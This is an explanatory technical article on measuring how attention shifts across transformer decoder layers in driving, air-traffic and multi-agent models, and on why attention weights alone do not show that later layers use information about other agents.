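# How attention changes across transformer decoder layers, and whether later layers use information about other agents

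## Attention, layers and agents: what is being asked

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a set of vectors, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token take in information from others, in proportions, called attention weights, that the network computes separately for each input. Language models use this design, as do many systems that forecast how road users will move or plan the path of an automated car. In these driving systems, a token may represent a pedestrian, a stretch of lane, or a vehicle at a single moment. Attention weights are easy to extract, so researchers often treat them as a sign of which road users a model takes into account. Some also treat changes in the weights from layer to layer as a sign of where in the network this happens.

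An agent is any entity whose behaviour such a model represents, such as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a player in a team or a robot. The ego is the agent whose action or trajectory the model is producing. Prediction is hard largely because what the ego does next depends partly on the other agents. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* that a driver who is cut off may brake suddenly or veer into the next lane. They add that the same past can lead to several futures, as when a car nears an intersection in a lane marked for both going straight and turning left.

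Suppose the ego car is approaching a junction on a route that goes straight on. A second car is coming from the right and will cross its path, and a third is parked at the kerb. The model plans to slow down. An analyst examines the decoder, the part of the network that produces the plan, and finds that in the first layer the ego's token places most of its attention weight on itself. In the last layer, most of the weight is on other tokens. The crossing car ranks high in both layers. These findings don't establish that the early layers work out the ego's own motion and pick out the cars that matter, or that the later layers base the plan on those cars.

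In *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction*, Kim, Yoon and Lee (2025) interpret a model in nearly this way. Their model has three attention layers and predicts when aircraft approaching Incheon airport in South Korea will land. For one flight, the first layer attends mainly to the flight itself, while the next two attend to two aircraft with similar predicted landing times. In another scene, the second and third layers both give high weight to a single neighbour. Kim, Yoon and Lee suggest that the model first estimates the landing time from the aircraft's own movement and then refines the estimate using nearby traffic, though they say this needs more extensive validation.

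Transformers don't always shift attention from self to surroundings in later layers, so an analyst has to measure the change for each model. In the road-traffic model of *T-Graphormer* (2025), many locations attend more strongly to one particular location than to their own earlier values in the last layer, but not in the first. In the robot-control model of *EWAM* (2026), attention shifts the opposite way. Tokens that represent the robot's actions give 10.6% of their attention to action tokens in layers 0–9 and 59.5% in layers 20–29, while the share going to language and image tokens falls from 75.4% to 25.2%.

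### What one layer computes

The transformer and its attention formula come from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A layer multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what a token is looking for, the key what it can be found by, and the value what it hands over. To update the ego's token, the layer takes the dot product of the ego's query with the key of every token it may read from. It divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, because dot products tend to grow with d and would otherwise leave the network hard to train. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides each by their sum, which yields positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and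 values of all tokens stacked in matrices Q, K and V, this is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

At the junction, let the ego's token read from four tokens, and let the scores, already divided by √d, take the following invented values.

| The ego reads from | Score, first layer | Weight, first layer | Score, last layer | Weight, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| itself | 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.20 |
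| the crossing car | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.20 |
| the parked car | 0 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.53 |
| a piece of lane | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.07 |

The self share, the fraction of the ego's attention that falls on its own tokens, drops from 0.61 to 0.20. The context share, the fraction that falls on everything else, rises from 0.39 to 0.80. These changes are a single observation, since the two shares add up to one. The other-agent share, the part of the context share that falls on other agents' tokens, also rises, from 0.31 to 0.73. All of that gain goes to the parked car, while the crossing car, the only one the ego needs to brake for, receives slightly less weight than before.

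A layer runs this computation several times in parallel, in "heads" that each have their own learned matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. "The ego's attention in the last layer" is therefore usually an average over heads that may behave quite differently.

What happens to the output matters as much for the junction question as the weights do. The layer does not replace the ego's vector with the result of attention but adds the result to it. Next comes a feed-forward part, a small network that processes each token separately, and the layer adds that output too. Leaving aside a normalisation step, a token's vector x changes in one layer as follows:

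x′ = x + (sum of the head outputs)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′), where FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned and are the same for every token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, where it stays until a later layer removes it.

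The feed-forward part moves no information between tokens, but it can do substantial computation on what attention has brought in. If the network computes anything like "the crossing car will get there first", it may well do so in a feed-forward part, where no attention weight records it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed a reading in which this part has its own "keys" and "values", and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes up that reading. Unlike the keys and values in attention, these are learned weights that stay the same for every scene, so they are not computed from the other cars in it.

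Because streams accumulate, what a token reads when it attends to itself changes with depth. In the table, the first layer already mixes some of the crossing car's value into the ego's vector. When the ego's token attends to itself three layers later, that vector may well still contain information about the crossing car. Elhage and colleagues believe that a token's stream often has space set aside for information about other tokens. *On the Feasibility of Image-Based Representations for Air Traffic Complexity Estimation* (2026) describes the same accumulation in a model of air traffic, where each aircraft's token comes to carry its separation from other aircraft alongside its own state. For language models, *LLMs Explain't* (2026) rejects the assumption that a position in the inner layers still stands for the word that entered there. So a high self share in a late layer does not show that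 the model is ignoring traffic, since information about traffic can enter the ego's vector in an early layer even if the self share there is also high.

### Encoders, decoders and time

The original transformer has two stacks of six layers. The encoder turns the input into context-rich vectors, and the decoder produces the output from them. The encoder uses self-attention, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence of tokens. The decoder uses self-attention among its own tokens and also cross-attention, in which the queries come from its tokens and the keys and values come from the encoder's output, called the memory. Waymo, the self-driving company, describes its forecasting model Wayformer as having a self-attention encoder that fuses the scene and a cross-attention decoder that attends to scene elements to produce trajectories.

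A model can also combine the two operations. *Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine and colleagues, 2021), a forecasting model, applies self-attention across agents in some layers and across time steps in others, and uses cross-attention from the agents' tokens to the road map. In *Apollo World* (2026), a driving simulator, each decoder layer first applies self-attention among the agents' queries and then cross-attention to neighbouring agents, lanes and waypoints. At the junction, "the ego attends to itself" can therefore mean either that the ego's decoder token attends to its own running vector or that it attends to the ego's entry in the memory, which the encoder has probably already mixed with information about the other cars.

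"Self-attention" is a misleading term in this setting. It refers to the operation in which the positions of one sequence attend to each other, so a layer is still a self-attention layer even if the ego puts all its weight on the crossing car. *T-Graphormer*, however, uses the word for a location attending to itself, and *EWAM* uses it for action tokens attending to action tokens as a group. "Ego-attention" is also misleading, because it can mean attention by the ego rather than to it. In *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (2024), only the ego vehicle issues a query, and the weights spread over seven vehicles, including the ego.

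Depth is also easy to confuse with time. A decoder layer is a stage of computation, while a decoding step produces the next piece of the output. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) treats a trajectory as a sequence of discrete motion tokens. A model can generate these one after another, as a language model generates words, and every step passes through all the layers. In *GGDriver* (2026), each decoder layer predicts the whole trajectory again, so later layers refine the plan rather than extend it further in time.

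Both kinds of progression occur in the route planner LEHD, one of the models that Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*. LEHD builds a tour through a set of points by choosing one point at a time, and it runs all six decoder layers again for every choice. A shift in attention could therefore appear across the layers, across the choices, or across both. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) reports a shift that looks just like the junction story but comes from a change in the situation, not from layer depth. Three agents in a simulated battle attend mainly to their own tokens at the start. By the fourth time step, the two that have met enemies have shifted their attention to them, and by the eighth, all three attend to the enemies.

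### Three claims in one

The conclusion about the junction contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

The claim that attention shares shift with depth concerns only the attention weights, so even a well-measured shift implies nothing about the plan. To establish the shift, an analyst needs the weights from every layer and head over many scenes, grouped by what the tokens represent, and must account for the number of tokens in each group. A few heat maps are not enough, because a chosen scene can show almost any pattern.

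The claim that the most-attended tokens stay the same across layers is about rankings, and it can be true or false regardless of how attention shares change. The crossing car could rank second in every layer while its weight triples, or one car could replace another at the top while the shares stay level. Testing the claim requires comparing the top few tokens in different layers and checking their agreement against what chance or proximity alone would produce. Even perfect agreement would show only that the same tokens attract weight throughout, not that the model identified the relevant car in early layers and used it in later ones.

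The remaining claim, that the output depends on other agents through the later layers, is causal, so attention weights cannot settle it. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) notes that in models that continue a sequence by a fixed rule, tokens the rule does not need can also receive attention, so the paper tests the rule by intervention. In a driving example from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), attention at an intersection highlighted the car straight ahead, which was leaving the junction and hardly affected the plan, but did not highlight the crossing car, which did affect it.

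This last claim has two parts that need different experiments. The first is whether the model conditions on other agents at all, meaning that its output changes when someone changes the information about them and holds everything else fixed. One test is to remove the crossing car from the input and recompute the plan. The second is where in the network the dependence runs, which requires intervening only in particular layers. Published experiments often address only the first part. *VLG-Drive* (2026) replaced selected features of the planner's memory with an average, recomputed the trajectories, and concluded that the predictions depend on a small set of places along the driving path. However, the replacement was made in every decoder layer at once, so the result doesn't show which layers mattered. In one of their tests, Askari and colleagues overwrote the vector of the current point before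 it entered LEHD's decoder. This measures how much the next choice depends on that point, but not which of the six layers use it.

Attention blocking can test layers separately because it stops selected tokens from attending to certain others in specific layers, while the rest of the network keeps running. Suppose the ego brakes for a crossing car, but drives on without slowing when that car is removed from the input. If the ego still plans to brake when it is blocked from attending to the car in the last layers alone, then the information needed for the plan had already reached the ego's residual stream by another route, perhaps in the first layer, where the ego was attending mostly to itself.

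## Finding where information about other agents can enter

To block information about the crossing car from reaching the ego's plan, an analyst needs to know every route that information can take. The analyst can find most of these routes from the architecture, before looking at any attention weights. For each layer, the analyst lists the tokens that the ego's token can attend to and works out what each one contains at that point.

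Some layers are closed to other agents because the ego's token can attend only to its own tokens or to the road. Other layers are free to condition on other agents because those agents' tokens are available, though nearly all the attention weight may go to other tokens. A few layers are built to condition on other agents because they attend only across agents or receive inputs that only describe what other agents do. These labels cover only direct access. Even a closed layer can use information about other agents that came in earlier, which is called leakage.

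### Leakage through the ego's own token

Suppose one entry in each token's vector records how fast the crossing car is approaching. At the start, this entry is 1 in the crossing car's token and 0 in all the others. For simplicity, assume the value matrix copies the entry unchanged, and ignore multiple heads, normalisation and the feed-forward parts.

In the first layer, the ego's attention weight on the crossing car is 0.22, as in the earlier table, so the ego's entry becomes 0 + 0.22 × 1 = 0.22. If the parked car's token also attends to the crossing car, with a weight of 0.30, its entry becomes 0.30.

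If a mask confines the ego to its own token in the second layer, the ego's self share is 1 and its other-agent share is 0, but the entry still grows to 0.22 + 1 × 0.22 = 0.44. Deleting the crossing car from the input would make the entry 0 and could change the plan.

Without the mask, the ego might put all its second-layer weight on the parked car. Its entry would then be 0.22 + 0.30 = 0.52. The attention map would point to the parked car, even though the information the ego picked up in this entry is about the moving car. Real networks mix tokens along many more routes. A careful reading of the design is enough to find them, but estimating how much information passes along each one takes further calculation.

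### Scene Transformer: separate layers for time and agents

Scene Transformer, by Ngiam and colleagues, has one token for every agent at every time step, including the future steps it predicts. In the time layers, a token attends only to the same agent's tokens. In the agent layers, it attends only to agents' tokens at the same time step, including its own. In the road layers, it attends to lanes, signs and traffic lights. The encoder has five time layers, five agent layers and four road layers. The decoder has four layers, in the order time, agent, time, agent.

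This layer order alone produces a shift in attention. In a time layer, the ego's self share is always 1 because only its own tokens are available. In an agent layer, it is below 1 whenever a second agent is present. The decoder begins with a time layer and ends with an agent layer, so a comparison of the two will show attention moving from the ego to others, even in an untrained network.

Information about the crossing car can reach the ego's tokens in the second of the 18 layers. Tokens for future steps start without any measurements, but the first layer, a time layer, lets the crossing car's future tokens attend to its observed motion. The second, an agent layer, then lets the ego's future tokens attend to the crossing car's. In later time layers, each agent's tokens still attend only to that agent's own tokens, but these already contain information about other agents. By the start of the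 decoder, the ego's tokens have passed through five agent layers. Scene Transformer never updates its road tokens, so attending to a lane adds information about the lane but not about traffic.

Two details complicate the counting. First, partway through the encoder, the network adds an artificial time step for each agent and an artificial agent whose tokens start as averages over all the agents. Attention to this artificial agent can bring in information about the crossing car without any direct attention to the car. Second, a mask determines which measurements the model receives. It hides every agent's future in ordinary forecasting but reveals one agent's full trajectory in conditional forecasting, so the same agent layers can then use information about where that agent actually went.

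Ngiam and colleagues also tried replacing each pair of time and agent layers with unrestricted attention. On the driving dataset Argoverse, this raised the average error of the best forecast from 0.609 to 0.639 metres. The restricted version forecasts more accurately, but the unrestricted one would suit a study of attention shifts better because its layers could divide attention freely between the ego and other agents.

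### MTR: refining a trajectory against an encoded scene

*Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents MTR, a forecasting model whose encoder represents each agent's observed track as one token and each stretch of road, up to about ten metres long, as another. All these tokens pass through six self-attention layers, in which each token attends to its 16 nearest neighbours. The crossing car may not be among the ego's 16, but information about it can still travel from one piece of lane to the next. A lane's token can therefore carry information about nearby cars, unlike in Scene Transformer.

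The encoder also predicts a future for every agent and adds an encoding of that future to the agent's token. When the decoder attends to the crossing car, it reads from a token that combines the car's past, its surroundings and a forecast of its motion. Adding these forecasts raised mean average precision, a score that rewards high confidence in correct trajectories, from 0.323 to 0.344.

The decoder starts with 64 queries for the ego, each tied to a typical destination called an intention point. A query's content starts at zero, so it enters the first layer with a destination and no information about the scene. In each of six layers, the following happens:

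1. The 64 queries attend to one another.
2. Each query attends to the encoded agents and, in a separate operation, to encoded pieces of road.
3. A small network combines the two results, and the layer predicts a trajectory for each query.

In the first layer, step 1 carries no information about the scene, whatever its weights are, because all the values are zero. Step 1 has a self share of 1 in every layer because all 64 queries belong to the ego. The queries initially contain nothing from the ego's observed track. That track is one of the encoded agents in step 2, and the encoder has already mixed it with its surroundings.

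In this design, agents and road have separate attention operations whose weights each add up to one, so attention cannot shift from cars to lanes. The balance between them depends on the small network in step 3, which has no attention weights. But *MTR++* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the MTR decoder with agents and road in a single set of keys, where such a shift could occur, so an analyst should check the code of the particular model.

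The available pieces of road also change between layers. Each layer can attend only to the 128 pieces nearest the trajectory that the previous layer predicted, so a lane may lose all its attention because it is no longer among them. The endpoint of that trajectory also sets the position part of the next layer's query. Information about the crossing car can therefore also reach later layers through the trajectory. If the car changes the trajectory in layer 1, it changes the query in layer 2, even if all attention to agents is blocked from layer 2 onwards.

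MTR's training makes it less plausible that early layers merely gather information for later ones. Every decoder layer has its own prediction head, and Shi and colleagues sum the losses of all the layers with equal weight. The first layer therefore has to produce a full forecast, and information about other agents can help it do so. A version with three decoder layers reached a mean average precision of 0.336, against 0.344 with six, and nine layers did not improve it further. But these models were trained separately, so the comparison does not show what the first three layers of the six-layer model do. The design also does not show how much MTR's accuracy depends on neighbouring agents, which requires a test on its outputs.

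Small changes to MTR can add routes for information about other agents. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) generates intention points separately for each scene, so the query contains information about the scene before the first layer. Whether that includes information about other agents depends on how the model computes the points. *MTR++* predicts several agents at once and lets their queries attend to one another, so attention between queries, which involved only the ego in MTR, becomes a direct route between agents. Mean average precision was 0.351 with attention only among each agent's own queries and 0.375 with attention across agents as well.

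### GameFormer: responding to the previous level's predictions

Huang, Liu and Lv (2023), in *GameFormer*, build their decoder on level-k game theory, which models how far people think ahead about one another. A level-0 agent acts without considering what others may do. A level-1 agent responds to others as if they were at level 0, a level-2 agent responds to level-1 agents, and so on. In GameFormer each level is a decoder layer, and its objective for agent i at level k is

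min over πᵢ of Lᵢᵏ(πᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ | π₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)

Here πᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the trajectories, with probabilities, that the model predicts for agent i at level k, and π₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ for those of all other agents one level down. The loss has two parts:

Lᵢᵏ = w₁ L_IL + w₂ L_Inter

The imitation loss, L_IL, is smaller when the predicted trajectory closest to what the agent actually did is accurate and has a high probability. The interaction loss, L_Inter, applies only from level 1 upwards and penalises closeness to other agents. For each of the agent's predicted trajectories and each time step, it adds a penalty of 1/(d + 1), where d is the distance to the nearest position that the previous level predicted for another agent. The penalty is 1 for a predicted overlap, 0.25 at three metres, and zero beyond a safety margin. The constants w₁ and w₂ set the balance between the two losses.

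Levels 1 and above are built to condition on other agents, because they receive those agents' predicted trajectories as extra tokens. Level 0 is independent only in that it does not receive these predictions. Before level 0 runs, a transformer encoder mixes all the agents' histories with one another and with the map. Level 0's query includes the ego's history after this mixing, and its keys and values include the other agents' encoded histories. Deleting the crossing car could therefore change the ego's level-0 trajectory.

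Those histories may even contain a fair amount of information about the future. In MTR, a small network uses similar encoded tokens to predict where each agent will go. Shi and colleagues report that its single prediction for eight seconds ahead was within six metres of the actual position for about 79% of agents, averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

Information about the ego can also leak into other agents' tokens. From level 1 on, a mask stops the ego from attending to its own predicted future from the previous level. But by then, self-attention has mixed the agents' predicted futures, so the crossing car's token may already reflect the ego's plan. The query also includes the ego's earlier trajectory directly.

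Huang and colleagues varied the number of levels above level 0 and measured how far the plan strayed from the human driver's path and how often it led to a collision.

| Highest level | Planning error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.946 | 3.84% |
| 1 | 0.885 | 3.05% |
| 2 | 0.853 | 2.77% |
| 3 | 0.842 | 2.69% |
| 4 | 0.833 | 1.98% |
| 5 | 0.817 | 2.45% |
| 6 | 0.821 | 2.38% |

The paper relates the low collision rate at level 4 to the limited depth of human reasoning. That explanation is doubtful because six levels worked best in the paper's forecasting test, and the paper attributes the decline at eight levels to unstable training and overfitting.

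Adding a level also adds a layer, so the table alone cannot show that the gains come from information about other agents. A better test keeps four levels but withholds the trajectories predicted by the previous level. The planning error then rises from 0.833 to 0.921 metres, undoing almost four fifths of the improvement over level 0, and the collision rate rises to 2.95%, undoing about half. The test also appears to withhold the ego's own earlier trajectory, which may account for some of this loss.

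Training without the interaction loss left the planning error almost unchanged at 0.842 metres, but raised the collision rate to 4.17%, higher than with level 0 alone. The model still received the other agents' predicted trajectories, so access to them was not enough to make its plans avoid collisions.

In another version, Huang and colleagues removed the intermediate trajectories and applied the loss only to the last layer. The planning error was 0.958 metres, slightly higher than with level 0 alone. This version lacked both the intermediate training signal and the exchange of predictions, so the result does not separate their effects.

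### The Multi-Agent Transformer: acting in turn

The Multi-Agent Transformer, or MAT, controls teams that share a goal, such as units in the video game StarCraft II. Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, give it an encoder that applies self-attention to the observations of all agents. The decoder then chooses one agent's action at a time. Agent m's policy is

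π(aₘ | ô₁, …, ôₙ, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

where ô₁ to ôₙ are the encoded observations of the whole team and a₁ to aₘ₋₁ are the actions of the agents that went before. A mask hides later agents' actions. The first agent therefore has no teammate's action to condition on, while the last has all of them. This is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the order of agents as an important modelling choice. It also means that an average over agents combines cases in which the decoder can use very different information.

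The word "self" is especially misleading in this decoder because each position takes in the previous item and produces the next, as in a language model. The token that will produce agent 3's action starts out as agent 2's action, so if it attends entirely to itself, it is attending to a teammate's action.

Each decoder block has a second attention operation, which connects actions with observations. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024), the queries come from the observations and the keys and values come from the actions, which reverses the usual direction of cross-attention. All the attention weight therefore falls on actions. Teammates' observations can still enter through the query, but the decoder's attention weights do not measure them.

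The published MAT models also can't be used to compare attention across blocks, because they have a single block with a single head in all the settings that Wen and colleagues list for StarCraft, simulated robots, robotic hands and football.

Wen and colleagues also tested a variant called MAT-Dec, which replaces the decoder with a separate policy for each agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this policy receives only the agent's own observation. The encoder remains as a critic, which estimates future reward to guide training, so teammates still influence what the policy learns. After training, what a teammate sees or does can affect the agent's action only if it changes the agent's own observation, which can easily happen because an agent may be able to see its teammates.

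MAT's win rate matched or exceeded MAT-Dec's on all 15 StarCraft tasks. Both won every game on five of them. The largest gap was on a task with a team of 25 marines, where MAT won 100% of games and MAT-Dec won 86.9%. The comparison does not show whether MAT gains from its teammates' observations or from their actions, because MAT-Dec lacks both.

### Direct access and mixed tokens

The table sorts the main layers by whether they give the ego direct access to other agents. The last column, which concerns leakage, gives the state of the tokens that supply the keys and values.

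| Layer | What the ego's token can attend to | Access to other agents | State of those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Transformer, time | its own tokens across time | closed | mixed after the first agent layer |
| Scene Transformer, agents | all agents at the same time step | built | mixed after the first agent layer |
| Scene Transformer, road | lanes, signs and traffic lights | closed | raw |
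| MTR decoder, queries | the ego's 64 queries | closed | empty in layer 1, then mixed |
| MTR decoder, agents | all agents, including the ego | free | mixed |
| MTR decoder, road | nearby pieces of road | closed | mixed |
| GameFormer, level 0 | all agents and the map | free | mixed |
| GameFormer, level 1 and above | the same, plus others' predicted futures | built | mixed |
| MAT decoder | actions of earlier agents | built, except for the first agent | raw in the first attention operation, mixed in the second |
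| MAT-Dec policy | no tokens, only its own observation | closed | not applicable |

A layer built to condition on other agents may still make little use of them. In Scene Transformer's agent layers, for example, the ego's own token is always available and can receive nearly all the attention weight.

### A checklist for reading an architecture

Before measuring attention, an analyst should answer four questions about each layer:

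- What does the ego's token contain when it enters the layer, and does that already include information about other agents?
- Are the keys and values raw or already mixed? Attention to a mixed token may bring in information about a different object from the one it is named after.
- Which masks apply, and do they differ between layers or agents? If two layers offer different sets of tokens, their attention shares may differ for that reason alone.
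- Do intermediate layers have their own loss? If so, each layer produces a forecast, and an analyst can compare these forecasts with and without the crossing car. If not, a middle layer may hold information about the car that only later layers turn into output.

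## Measuring attention shares layer by layer

Once an analyst knows which tokens the ego can attend to in each layer, measuring how its attention divides among them takes five steps:

1. Choose the query tokens, meaning the tokens whose attention is of interest. In a planner, these are usually the ego's tokens in the decoder.
2. Sort the keys into groups, such as the ego's own tokens, other agents, the map and the planned route. Attention sinks, which receive much attention while passing on little information, need a group of their own.
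3. For each query, head and layer, add up the attention weights within each group.
4. Average these sums over queries, heads and scenes.
5. Plot the averages against depth, with one line per group.

For one scene with N query tokens and H heads, the share of group g in layer l is

S(g, l) = (1 / NH) × Σ α(q, k, h, l), summed over all queries q, all heads h and all keys k in g

where α is the attention weight from query q to key k. This is the self share when g is the ego's own tokens, the other-agent share when g is other agents' tokens, and the context share when g is everything but the ego's tokens. *EWAM* divides the attention on one group by the attention on all groups, which gives the same result because each query's weights add up to one in each head.

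Within the same network, the choice of queries can reverse the trend in attention to the same group of keys. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, examined a driving model that looks at camera images, writes an explanation of the scene and then writes a trajectory. With the words of the explanation as queries, the share of attention on image tokens rose from 2.9% in a shallow layer to 11.5% in the final one. With the trajectory as queries, it fell from 2.5% to 1.8%.

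The grouping has a limit too. Shares are comparable only within one attention operation, so agents and road in MTR need separate plots.

### Share and lift in a small example

A group can have a large share simply because it has many tokens. Attention lift corrects for this by dividing a group's share of attention by its share of the tokens:

lift(g, l) = S(g, l) / (n_g / n)

Here n_g is the number of tokens in the group and n is the number of tokens the query can attend to. Uniform attention would give a lift of 1.

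Suppose the ego's token can attend to itself, 4 other agents and 20 pieces of map. The table gives invented shares for three layers, with the lift in brackets.

| Group | Tokens | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego | 1 | 0.60 (15) | 0.40 (10) | 0.25 (6.25) |
| Other agents | 4 | 0.10 (0.63) | 0.20 (1.25) | 0.25 (1.56) |
| Map | 20 | 0.30 (0.38) | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.63) |

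A group's share is the total attention it receives, while its lift reflects how much an average token in the group receives. The four agents make up 4/25, or 0.16, of the tokens, so their lift in layer 1 is 0.10/0.16 = 0.63. By layer 3 it is 1.56, and an analyst could fairly report that other agents go from receiving less than uniform attention to receiving more. But the map gains more total attention than the agents do. The ego's share drops by 0.35 over the three layers, of which 0.20 goes to the map and 0.15 to the agents.

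Weighted by each group's token share, the lifts always sum to 1, so when the ego's lift falls, the average lift of the other groups must rise. To check whether agents have gained attention relative to the map, we can leave out the ego and calculate the agents' fraction of the context share. This is 25% in layer 1 (0.10 of 0.40) and 33% in both layer 2 and layer 3. Agents therefore gain relative to the map only between layers 1 and 2. The rise in their lift from 1.25 to 1.56 between layers 2 and 3 comes entirely from the drop in the ego's share.

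The maximum possible lift depends on the size of the group. If a group received all the attention, its lift here would be 25 for the ego but only 1.25 for the map. Also, n should count only unmasked tokens. Many driving models reserve a fixed number of slots for nearby agents and mask the empty ones, and counting the masked slots makes the agents' lift look too low.

### A driving study with 280 tokens

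*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) measured attention by group in three models trained to drive in simulation. The models learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They share the same architecture and training data but have different rewards. The "basic" reward penalises only collisions, running red lights and leaving the road. The "minimal" reward adds incentives to follow the route and make progress. The "complete" reward also encourages comfort and penalises speeding and coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

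Each model receives 280 tokens. The table shows how the complete model divides its attention among them, averaged over 50 recorded traffic scenarios. The lifts are calculated from the shares, except for the ego, where the paper gives the lift and the share is calculated from it. The figure for traffic lights is the remainder after subtracting the other categories.

| Group | Tokens | Share | Lift |
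|---|---|---|---|
| Ego, at 5 moments | 5 | about 5% | 2.8 |
| Eight nearest agents, at 5 moments | 40 | 5.6% | 0.39 |
| Road points | 200 | 52.1% | 0.73 |
| Traffic lights | 25 | about 21% | about 2.3 |
| Route waypoints | 10 | 16.4% | 4.6 |

In the complete model, the other-agent share rises from 3.9% when the risk of collision is low to 6.8% when it is high, a large relative increase. Agents supply 40 of the 280 tokens, or 14.3%, so their lift rises from 0.27 to 0.48. Even when risk is high, they receive less than half of what uniform attention would give them. These figures come from the 16 scenarios in which attention to agents tracked risk most closely, so the selection ensured some increase.

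These numbers describe only one layer. Benabdelouahad and colleagues took the weights from the encoder's first cross-attention layer, where 16 learned query vectors collect information from the 280 tokens, and averaged them over the queries and heads. None of the queries is an ego token. The collected information then passes through four self-attention layers, whose weights they did not analyze. The study can therefore show how attention responds to risk in the first layer, but not whether it shifts from the ego to other agents in later layers.

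The paper also makes claims about attention per token that do not fit its own shares. In the complete model, an agent token receives on average 5.6%/40 = 0.14% of the attention and a road token 52.1%/200 = 0.26%, nearly twice as much. However, the paper states that in one scenario agent tokens receive five to eight times as much attention as road tokens during danger. Since there are five road tokens for every agent token, the agents' total share would then be 1 to 1.6 times the road's.

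In that scenario, the road's share is about 42%, both on average and during braking, and the route's is about 16%. With these shares, a fivefold ratio would give agents 42%, leaving nothing for the ego or the traffic lights, and an eightfold ratio would take the total above 100%. The road's share could be lower at particular moments, but the only agent share the paper gives for the complete model in this scenario is 14.4%, during calm phases. The claim that a route token receives less attention than an agent token has the same problem, because agents would need more than 64% of the attention when the route holds 16%.

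The comparison between rewards is more convincing. The route receives 33.5% of attention in the minimal model, 16.4% in the complete one and 7.1% in the basic one. The three models drive almost equally accurately, so similar performance doesn't imply a similar division of attention. However, the basic model's figure comes from three scenarios, and the comparison uses one trained network per reward. All three networks started from the same random seed, but the differences could still be due to chance because training runs with different rewards diverge anyway. The comparison needs repeating with several networks per reward to show how much attention varies when the reward stays the same.

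### Pooling scenes can hide or reverse a relationship

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also calculated the correlation between collision risk and the other-agent share of attention in two ways. When they pooled all 3,676 time steps from the 50 scenarios, the rank correlation was 0.088. When they calculated a correlation within each scenario and then averaged, it was 0.291, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.125 to 0.442.

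Four invented observations show how this can happen. In a quiet suburb, risk rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other-agent share from 2% to 4%. In a busy city street, risk rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the share from 10% to 12%. The share rises with risk in both places, yet the correlation across all four observations is about −0.5, because the city street has a higher share but lower risk on average.

Correlations cannot exceed 1, which squeezes high values together, so the analyst spreads them out with the Fisher transform before averaging. The analyst converts each correlation ρ to z = arctanh(ρ), averages the z values, and takes tanh of that average to get the combined correlation.

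The gap between 0.088 and 0.291 also reflects a difference in the data, since the lower figure includes all 50 scenarios and the higher one leaves out 19 in which risk hardly varied. Pooling the remaining 31 would have isolated the effect of pooling. The paper also reports that 80.6% of the individual correlations are statistically significant. That percentage is probably too high, because the time steps are a tenth of a second apart and so are far from independent. A more useful check controls for the number of agents in the scene, since danger might coincide with heavier traffic. The correlation barely changed, from 0.262 to 0.247.

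Calculating the shares in each scene first and then giving every scene equal weight keeps long recordings and crowded scenes from dominating the depth profile. *EWAM* does this with 50 robot tasks and resamples the tasks to obtain confidence intervals. Plotting each scene's curve as well shows whether the average trend is typical or comes from a few scenes.

### Attention sinks

A sink can distort every share in a layer. Most research on sinks is about language models, where the sink is usually the first token. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium, even though that token typically carries little meaning.

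They trace this to two features of the design. First, softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one, even when no token is relevant. Second, a causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so the first token is the only one that every token can attend to.

To test the first cause, Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which lets the weights sum to less than one. With three irrelevant tokens that each score −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, while the altered version gives each 0.04. In two otherwise identical GPT-2 models, the first token's share of attention was 46% with ordinary softmax and 4% with the altered version. To test the second cause, they let the first ten tokens attend to one another freely, and a sink still formed, but on the fifth token.

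*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail why the first token becomes a sink. Every later token averages information from several others, which evens out its vector. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector keeps more extreme values, and a few neurons in the feed-forward part of an early layer amplify them. When Li and colleagues stopped a later token in Llama-2-7B from attending to anything before it, that token became a sink too.

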